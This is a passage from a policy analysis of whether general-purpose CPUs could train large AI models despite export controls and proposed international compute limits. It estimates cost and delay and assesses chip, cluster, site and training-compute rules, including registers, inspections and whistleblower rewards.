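At the faster rates, even a thousandfold penalty lasts less than five years. In 2020, Khan and Mann equated a thousandfold advantage with 26 years of CPU progress. Most of the difference comes from software. They were comparing the efficiency of chips, and their figure corresponds to CPUs improving by about 31 per cent a year while the amount of arithmetic stays fixed. If software also cuts the arithmetic needed by two-thirds each year, the 26 years fall to about five. Raising the rate of CPU improvement from 31 to 37 per cent then shortens this by only a couple of months.

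Both answers can be right. CPUs might take 26 years to match the efficiency of a 2020 AI chip, but they could train a model as capable as one from 2020 much sooner, because a later model needs far less arithmetic to reach the same ability.

Many developers can't afford what a model costs on AI chips today, so they would have to wait longer. A developer with a budget of B has to wait

ln(k × C ÷ B) ÷ ln(h × s) years.

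At the faster rates, a developer with $100,000 could afford to train a model that now costs $10 million on AI chips in about 3.3 years, or in 4.7 years on CPUs if k is 8. A smaller budget lengthens both waits by the same amount, so a k of 8 adds about a year and a half whatever the budget.

That is a short delay compared with the five and a half to eight years that on-chip mechanisms might take to develop and spread. By the time most AI chips had the mechanisms, a model that costs $10 million to train on AI chips today might cost between about $1,000 and $34,000 to train on CPUs, if the faster rates continued. The fourth premise fails for a rule meant to keep a fixed capability out of reach, unless progress slows greatly.

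### Why better software doesn't bring CPUs nearer the frontier

Developers using AI chips benefit from the same algorithms. After a year and a half at the faster rates, a model that costs $10 million to train on AI chips today would cost about $10 million on CPUs, but only about $1.2 million on AI chips. A company that still spent $10 million on AI chips could do eight times as much training, so its model would still be ahead.

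If both developers have the same budget and k stays at 8, the CPU developer remains about a year and a half behind. In practice the lag would probably grow, because the leading companies keep spending more on training. If they tripled their spending every year and the CPU developer's spending stayed flat, the eightfold difference in training would become 216-fold after three years.

Algorithms that suit CPUs well are an exception, since they lower k itself. SLIDE did this for one type of network by skipping most of the arithmetic. Better tuning of CPU software also lowers k by raising utilisation, but utilisation can't exceed 100 per cent, and no real training run comes near that. If the Xeon 6980P went from 15 per cent utilisation to 100 per cent while the H100 stayed at 40, k would fall from 6.5 to about 1.

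### How reliable the growth rates are

The hardware figure of 1.37 comes from AI chips, but the formula should use a rate for CPUs. The earlier estimate of 16 per cent a year may be too low for CPUs with matrix extensions. Even so, using it with software progress of 3 times a year would only lengthen the wait for k = 1,000 from 4.9 years to 5.5.

The rate of software progress matters far more and is much less certain. The older estimate of a doubling about every nine months is about 2.5 times a year. In December 2025, Ho and colleagues and the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published estimates ranging from about 3 to 60 times a year. The next table keeps CPU improvement at 16 per cent and varies the software rate.

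| Yearly software gain | Years for k = 8 | Years for k = 50 | Years for k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | 26 | 47 |
| 2.5 times | 2.0 | 3.7 | 6.5 |
| 3 times | 1.7 | 3.1 | 5.5 |
| 10 times | 0.8 | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| 60 times | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.6 |

Part of the disagreement probably comes from what researchers count as software progress. A narrow estimate covers only improvements that let a model learn the same thing with less computation. A broader one compares the training compute of an old model with that of a newer, smaller model that gets the same test scores, so it also counts gains from better training data and from learning from the answers of stronger models.

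The broader measure is more relevant to a developer trying to reach a known capability on CPUs, because they can also learn from published methods and existing models. But it may exaggerate progress if developers have trained their models for the tests. A rate of 60 would also be hard to sustain. After three years, it would reduce a run of 10²⁵ FLOP to less than 5 × 10¹⁹, which one H100 could do in about a day and a half. Even a rate of 3 is enough to make the wait short, so the case against the fourth premise doesn't depend on the highest estimates.

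### Progress under a strict agreement

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) discusses a proposed international agreement that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor those above 10²² FLOP. Owners would have to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. If governments also restricted chip development and research on algorithms, the yearly gains might fall to 1.06 for hardware and 1.5 for software. These rates are assumptions about an agreement that nobody has tried, and secret research could make the actual gains larger.

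Slower progress also lets developers make up for slow chips by training for longer. When progress is fast, a very long run is pointless because a developer who starts later with better chips and algorithms can still finish first. The longest sensible run lasts about 1 ÷ ln(h × s) years, which is about eight and a half months at the faster rates and 2.2 years under the assumed agreement. Rahman likewise assumes that a developer evading the agreement has at most two years for a run.

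About 400 Xeon 6980Ps running at 15 per cent utilisation could do 10²⁴ FLOP in two years. They would cost about $10 million, including their servers and network. Their combined peak speed would equal that of about 107 H100s, which would be far above the registration limit if the limit counted CPUs.

After five years at the slower rates, training a model of the same ability would take only about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP. A CPU cluster with the peak speed of 14 H100s could do this in two years for about $1 million. The run would then have to be monitored but would not be banned, and the cluster would be too small to need registration, unless governments lowered the limits as algorithms improved.

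However, small groups of unregistered AI chips would be an easier way to evade such an agreement than CPUs. Rahman's simulation suggests that two unregistered groups of 16 H100s, connected by an ordinary internet link, could already do 10²⁴ FLOP with $1.6 million of hardware. CPUs would become important mainly if governments tracked down almost all AI chips, including those in small groups.

### Developments that could change the estimates

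Lower precision would probably raise k. Nvidia has put its effort into short floating-point formats, and the Xeon 6980P can't multiply the 8-bit ones. The Xeon can multiply 8-bit integers, but they are a poor substitute, and Nvidia has cut back on that format. Dongarra's slides show its peak speed falling from 4,500 trillion operations per second on the B200 to 250 trillion on Rubin. CPU makers can adopt new formats, as they did with BF16, the 16-bit format that Google introduced for its AI chips, but until they do, CPUs are at a greater disadvantage.

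Sparse models could lower k. A mixture-of-experts model needs a lot of memory for the amount of arithmetic it does, and each of its sub-networks may process only a small batch of tokens, which means working with small matrices. Small matrices leave much of a GPU idle, and Lockwood thinks Arm's matrix units are well suited to them. But developers design these models to run efficiently on GPUs, for example by collecting tokens from many chips before each sub-network processes them. A much sparser design might favour CPUs, provided it learned as well as current ones do.

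CPUs could also benefit if governments limited cluster size, because a small group of AI chips has limited memory. In Rahman's simulation, small groups can hold only fairly small models, so developers train them for longer than is efficient. A server with several terabytes of ordinary memory could hold a larger model. Avoiding the inefficiency entirely would make training 1.6 times as effective at 10²⁵ FLOP and nearly five times as effective at 10²⁶ FLOP. Neither gain is enough to offset a k of 8, and splitting the run among many more CPU servers would introduce other losses.

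Outside such limits, a lasting shortage of fast memory is unlikely to help CPUs much, because AI developers adapt quickly. Lockwood notes that Intel took seven quarters to ship a CPU with high-bandwidth memory after announcing it. In the seven quarters after ChatGPT's release, programmers introduced at least four major methods for running models with less memory or using the hardware better. Those methods were for inference, but developers have similar incentives to save memory in training.

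AI agents, which use tools and carry out tasks over many steps, may also make the number of CPUs in the world grow quickly. An agent's language model usually runs on a GPU, while CPUs run the code it writes, search databases and move data. Nvidia puts the resulting expansion of the CPU market at $200 billion, according to Shrout. Arm's chief executive, Rene Haas, predicts that the number of cores per chip could double or quadruple fairly soon (Maruccia, *Arm CEO predicts CPUs will scale to extreme core counts*). Both companies sell CPU chips or designs, so they have an interest in high forecasts. The analyst Ian Cutress thinks the industry has not yet worked out how much CPU capacity agents need, according to 华尔街见闻's *为何每个人突然又讨论CPU了*.

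None of this directly lowers k for someone buying new hardware. ITmedia expects GPUs to remain important for training language models even as agents create more work for CPUs. Many of the CPUs companies are buying for agents, including AMD's, also lack matrix extensions.

A larger stock of CPUs could still make large training runs possible for more companies, because a company that already owns the chips pays only for electricity and loses only the chips' other work. Suppose a cloud provider had 100,000 CPUs as fast as the Xeon 6980P, idle for eight hours every night. At 15 per cent utilisation, they could do 10²⁵ FLOP in about 88 nights. The run would take longer in practice, because the provider would need fast connections between the servers and would have to save and reload the half-trained model every day. Few companies today have that many idle CPUs with matrix extensions, but more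 will if Intel and AMD make the extensions standard and demand from agents rises and falls over the day.

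## Rules that would reach general-purpose processors

Rules to stop developers from training on CPUs could cover the chips, clusters of chips, the sites and companies that run them, or the training itself. The more directly a rule targets training, the less the type of chip matters, but the more the regulator relies on records, inspectors and informants to find out what the machines are doing.

### Exempting, controlling or weakening the chip

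The US export rules already cover some CPUs, apparently by accident. BIS, the US export-control office, could exempt them, continue to control them by performance, or accept versions with the matrix extension disabled.

An exemption would mainly benefit the companies that make and buy ordinary servers. According to CSET, 27 per cent of Intel's 2023 revenue came from China, although that includes all its products, not just server CPUs. CSET expects that even narrow restrictions would make Chinese companies fear wider ones. They might then switch early to Chinese designers such as Loongson, T-Head and HiSilicon, giving those designers more money to catch up with Intel and AMD. The US would also lose influence over buyers who no longer needed its CPUs.

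However, CSET points out that exempting CPUs would give China more capacity for running models, which would free its AI chips for training. An exemption would also need a definition of a CPU. Without an upper limit on performance, a company could add general-purpose cores to an AI chip and claim the exemption. BIS could exempt CPUs up to a TPP of 4,800, the limit it already uses for chips not meant for data centres. That would exempt Intel's Xeon 8592+, which has a TPP of about 3,040, but not a chip like China's LX2, at 7,680.

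Controlling CPUs by performance, as the current text does, avoids the problem of definition. However, it does not cover CPUs without matrix extensions, such as AMD's EPYC 9755, which has a TPP of only about 700, and it does nothing about CPUs already in China. It burdens exporters, their customers who have no interest in AI, and the factories that make chips to other companies' designs.

Those factories need a way to recognise a suspicious design. Because the old warning sign depended on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which few CPUs have, CSET recommends a separate one for CPUs. The presumption that factories must now apply fills much of this gap, because it covers large designs with or without HBM. It also creates extra work for Chinese companies that design ordinary server CPUs and lack approval.

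Governments could also impose controls at the design stage. Designers of AI chips usually create their own instruction set, the list of commands a chip can carry out, but nearly all CPU designers rely on technology from Intel, AMD, Arm or a supplier of cores based on the RISC-V instruction set. If BIS controlled finished CPUs but not this technology, a Chinese company could license a fast core and have its own chip made. CSET recommends that BIS check whether its rules already cover licences for instruction sets and core designs, and consider controlling them if not.

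Such a control would come too late for the LX2. Dongarra reports that the chip already uses Armv9, a recent version of Arm's instruction set, and Sun Yat-sen University describes the processors as domestically designed. A control might still keep later improvements from Chinese designers. But anyone can use the RISC-V instruction set without paying for a licence, so for RISC-V, governments could control only the ready-made cores that suppliers sell. To spare phone makers, a control would have to apply only to server cores or matrix extensions, because most phones use Arm's instruction set.

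Disabling the matrix extension would interfere least with ordinary computing, and CSET expects Intel and AMD to do it anyway to keep their Chinese customers. Without AMX, an Intel core's peak training speed falls to about an eighth. The LX2 would lose less, since *High-Order Spectral Element Methods for Wave Propagation on ARM Multicore CPU* (2026) puts the peak of its matrix units at about four times that of its vector units. If a Xeon 6980P without AMX still achieved 15 per cent utilisation, its penalty factor k against the H100 would rise from 6.5 to about 52. If the vector units reached 40 per cent utilisation because they are easier to keep busy, k would be about 20.

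Most customers would not notice the change, and AI programs would still run. *Correlation Is Not Enough* (2026) compared a Xeon server that had AMX with an older, rented one without it. On the older machine, the software ignored a request for 16-bit arithmetic and used 32-bit numbers. Slower chips would mostly affect companies that run models on CPUs.

The change would have to be physical, because software might reverse any other kind. It would also have to apply to nearly all new CPUs if the aim was to limit training everywhere and not only in China. Intel and AMD would then have to abandon their plan to put the ACE matrix instructions into everything from servers to notebooks. But the CPUs people already own would keep their matrix extensions.

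### Counting CPUs in a cluster

A limit on the size of clusters could cover old and new chips alike. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI (2025), is the strictest detailed proposal, and Rahman later tested the limits it sets. The United States and China would lead a coalition to stop anyone from building an AI capable of destroying humanity. Members would have to keep every "covered chip cluster" in a declared facility that inspectors could visit.

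A cluster is covered if it exceeds 16 H100s in either computing capacity (15,824 trillion 16-bit operations per second) or accelerator memory (1,280 gigabytes). Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the connections between their servers total more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they work together over a network.

The draft defines AI chips as specialised chips designed mainly for AI, but adds that the term may include other hardware that people can effectively repurpose. Its definition of a cluster is broader, covering "any set of AI chips or networked cluster" above the limit, and its examples include every supercomputer. In their notes, Scher and colleagues write that no clear line separates AI chips from other chips, so they rely on total computing capacity. Owners of chips above the limit must submit to monitoring if the chips could train or run AI models. The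 draft therefore covers a large enough group of CPUs.

It is less clear how the resulting duties apply to CPUs. Each country's register must list the AI chips in its covered clusters, and the country must give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chip. A supercomputing centre would have to declare a CPU machine, but it would have to list each processor only if CPUs counted as repurposed hardware. The drafters leave the exact definition to an unwritten annex.

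The table shows how many CPUs it takes to pass the limit, based on peak 16-bit speed. The Intel and AMD figures use base clock speeds. The fourth row is for a CPU with a TPP of 1,600, the lowest value that the US thresholds for AI chips cover.

| CPU | Peak speed (trillion FLOP/s) | Chips needed | Two-processor servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Xeon 6980P | 262 | 61 | 31 |
| LX2 | 240 | 66 | 33 |
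| Intel Xeon 8592+ | 125 | 128 | 64 |
| CPU with a TPP of 1,600 | 100 | 159 | 80 |
| AMD EPYC 9755 | 44 | 360 | 180 |

The agreement also allows a cluster's capacity to be measured in TPP. By that measure, only 33 LX2s would exceed the limit, because the chip is unusually fast with 8-bit numbers.

Scher and colleagues wanted a limit that ordinary people would not cross by accident. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and few individuals own that many. But applied to CPUs, the limit would affect businesses that have nothing to do with AI. Banks, universities and web hosts commonly have 180 servers in one building. Chips in the same place count together, so a data centre that rents space to hundreds of small companies might be a covered cluster even if no single tenant exceeded the limit.

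The full set of duties would be hard to apply to such businesses. The coalition's technical body would have to approve every transfer of a chip and supervise the destruction of broken ones. Countries would also try to keep AI chips away from unrelated computers, which makes little sense when a CPU that runs a website could also train a model.

A higher limit for CPUs would spare some of these owners without making banned training faster. Sixteen H100s at 40 per cent utilisation would take about five years to do 10²⁴ FLOP, the most the agreement allows for a training run. CPUs with the same peak speed would take more than 13 years at 15 per cent utilisation. The limit for CPUs could therefore be about 2.7 times as high, or roughly 160 Xeon 6980Ps or 960 EPYC 9755s. The technical body would have to lower it if better software raised CPU utilisation.

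The memory limit is less useful for CPUs. Rahman recommended it because memory restricts the size of the model that a group of chips can hold, and slow chips with a lot of memory could otherwise stay below the compute limit. He estimates that it would raise the cost of secretly training a 10²⁵ FLOP model by about half. But he would count only HBM, partly to avoid covering workstations and film-rendering machines. A cluster of 10,000 EPYCs has no HBM, so it would never reach the limit. The LX2 is an exception. Each chip has 32 gigabytes of HBM, so 41 of them would pass the memory limit, while it would take 66 to pass the compute limit.

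A rule that also counted ordinary memory would cover far too many machines. The Xeon server in *Correlation Is Not Enough* has two 32-core processors and a terabyte of memory, so two of these servers would exceed the 1,280-gigabyte threshold. At about 3 GHz, their four processors would have only 2.5 per cent of the computing power that the agreement allows without registration. For most CPU clusters, a regulator would have to rely on computing speed alone.

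### Watching sites and organisations

Rahman assesses several measures against developers who try to avoid registration by spreading a training run over many small sites. He finds that a developer could exceed every existing or proposed compute threshold this way, though it would cost more than training in one place. His ratings assume that the developer uses AI chips. The last column, which is not part of his assessment, covers how well each measure would work for CPUs.

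| Measure | Against companies and other non-state groups | Against states | Burden on others | Use for CPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Register of chips that report their location | high | medium | low | poor: too many chips |
| Whistleblower rewards | high | low | very low | good |
| Memory limit of 1,280 GB | medium | medium | low | poor: little HBM |
| Short-notice inspections | medium | medium | low | fair: sites look ordinary |
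| Caps on internet speed | high | low | extreme | no better |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | very low | very low | medium | no better |

Rahman recommends the first four measures and rejects the last two. The chip register has the best combination of ratings, but it would be the hardest to extend to CPUs. An extended register would involve almost every organisation that owns a server, and most chips already in use could not report their location.

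Registering supercomputing centres would be much easier. There are few of them, many are publicly funded, and their owners often publicise the machines, as LineShine's did. Centres usually log who ran each job, on how many processors and for how long. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would occupy all of LineShine for at least 75 days, so the scientists waiting to use it would notice. The main burden would be on researchers, who might have to explain large jobs in advance. Registration would miss commercial data centres and any machine that a government kept secret.

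According to Ansari, a regulator can already use power data to find large computing sites, and infrared images can show the heat from undeclared ones. But power data alone cannot show what the machines are running, and Ansari found no published study of how often this method raises false alarms. An inspector would also need to know which chips were drawing the power, because on the cost assumptions used earlier, a megawatt of H100s does about seven times as much training as a megawatt of Xeons.

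Power monitoring is least helpful for slow runs. The 400 Xeons that could do 10²⁴ FLOP in two years would draw only about 300 kilowatts, and a small factory can use as much. Training BLOOM, an open language model, took half that power on average, or about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day by Ansari's figures.

Many developers would rent CPUs instead of buying them, and their cloud providers could check who they are. Ansari describes checks on a customer's identity, owners, key staff and stated purpose. In January 2024, BIS proposed such checks for foreign customers of American cloud companies. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* calls their future uncertain because President Trump revoked the order behind them a year later.

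Providers could also use their billing records, which show the type of chip and the number of hours each customer has used. Ansari reports a proposal for warnings when a customer's total reaches some fraction of a compute threshold, which would not require the provider to look at the customer's data or code. If the warning came at a tenth of 10²⁴ FLOP, a customer using H100s would reach it after about 70,000 chip-hours, or a hundred chips for a month, and few customers outside AI would use so many. A customer using Xeon 6980Ps would reach it after about 710,000 chip-hours, or a thousand chips for a month, which a large shop or video service might use routinely.

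The provider would need another signal to separate these customers from developers. Ansari mentions the share of instructions that are multiplications followed by additions, which is high in AI work. A provider might also measure how long each customer keeps the matrix units busy, since websites make little use of them. Scientific users would still cause false alarms, and a developer could disguise the job, divide it among several providers or use their own machines, for which no provider has billing records.

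People who work on a secret training run may be the best source of information about it. Rahman points out that whistleblower rewards need no new hardware and become more effective as a project needs more staff, so they should suit CPU training well. The American model is the Securities and Exchange Commission's programme, which pays informants a share of the resulting penalties and protects them from retaliation. The Senate's bill on chip smuggling would apply the same idea to export violations, but it would not reward people who report an illegal training run on lawfully bought CPUs. Rahman therefore proposes a separate programme for unauthorised training.

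Rewards work less well against states, because an employee of a secret government project abroad has much more to fear and may have no safe way to report it. Rahman would combine rewards with financial investigation and short-notice inspections. Large purchases of AI chips stand out in company accounts, but an $82 million order for Xeons and their servers would look like an ordinary data centre expansion.

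Inspections have a precedent in nuclear arms control. Rahman notes that the United States and Russia carried out 18 inspections a year of each other's facilities between 2011 and 2022. Inspectors can recognise a missile on sight, but to identify training on CPUs they would have to examine the software, job logs and traffic between machines. A company might reasonably object to showing them its customers' data. Inspections are therefore more useful for following up a tip than for searching ordinary data centres at random.

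### Limits on training, whatever the hardware

A limit on training compute applies to CPUs and AI chips alike. Besides the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, California's SB 53, a law since September 2025, covers developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. They must publish information about risks and report incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million, according to Rahman. These laws do not burden web hosts or banks that own many CPUs, because the duties begin only when someone trains a large enough model on them.

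Scher and colleagues would use limits of this kind alongside their rule on clusters. Their general ban starts at 10²⁴ FLOP. For models that already existed when the agreement began, they would ban further training above 10²³ FLOP, because the weights of many powerful models are already public and cannot be withdrawn. The lower limit matters for CPUs because further training of 10²³ FLOP would cost about $710,000 on Xeon 6980Ps, compared with $110,000 on H100s. A company that could afford the training on H100s could often afford it on CPUs.

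The draft also includes a rule meant to stop developers from getting round the limits by changing the number format. The limits apply to the total operations or their equivalent in 16-bit operations, whichever is higher, so training with 8-bit numbers would not lower the count. If the equivalent depended on bit length, each 32-bit operation would count as two, and older CPUs that cannot do 16-bit arithmetic would reach the limit after half as many operations.

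A declared training run can be checked without relying on any feature of the chip. The usual rule of thumb estimates a dense model's training compute in advance from its size and the amount of training data, whatever the hardware. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* lists the ability to estimate compute before training and verify it afterwards among the advantages of using compute as a trigger for regulation.

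Under the agreement Scher and colleagues propose, a developer planning a run above 10²² FLOP would have to submit its training code, data and compute estimate before starting. American and Chinese inspectors would visit the site, check that the code used only approved methods, and give written permission. The technical body could then ask for copies of the partly trained model at any time and order a pause if its abilities looked dangerous.

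An inspector with the code, the data and two successive copies of the model could also repeat the training steps between the two copies on another machine. The result should closely match the second copy, but may not be identical because different processors round numbers slightly differently. A close match would show that the developer had described that part of the run honestly, but would not rule out another run in progress.

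Inspectors could look for undeclared training runs by comparing a cluster's capacity with the work its owner has declared. This is easier for AI chips, which do little besides AI. A cluster of 1,000 Xeon 6980Ps has about 2.2 million chip-hours available in 90 days, most of which might go to databases, websites and simulations. If the logs accounted for 90 per cent of that time, the rest would still be enough for about 3 × 10²² FLOP, three times the level at which training needs approval. Inspectors would therefore have to account for nearly all the cluster's work, including work unrelated to AI.

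CPU clusters too small to require registration would escape even that check. A cluster at the limit of 16 H100-equivalents, running at 15 per cent utilisation, could do 10²² FLOP in about seven weeks. Not reporting the run would break the agreement, but the coalition would probably learn of it only from an informant or from the finished model. Existing laws also rely on self-reported figures, so they have the same weakness on a larger scale.

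A compute limit also has to change as algorithms improve, and regulators disagree about whether to raise or lower it. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the EU's threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP, because a growing number of models exceed the current one and not all of them are unusually capable. Keeping a fixed level of ability out of reach would instead require lowering the threshold. Under Scher and colleagues' proposal, the head of the technical body could lower a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it.
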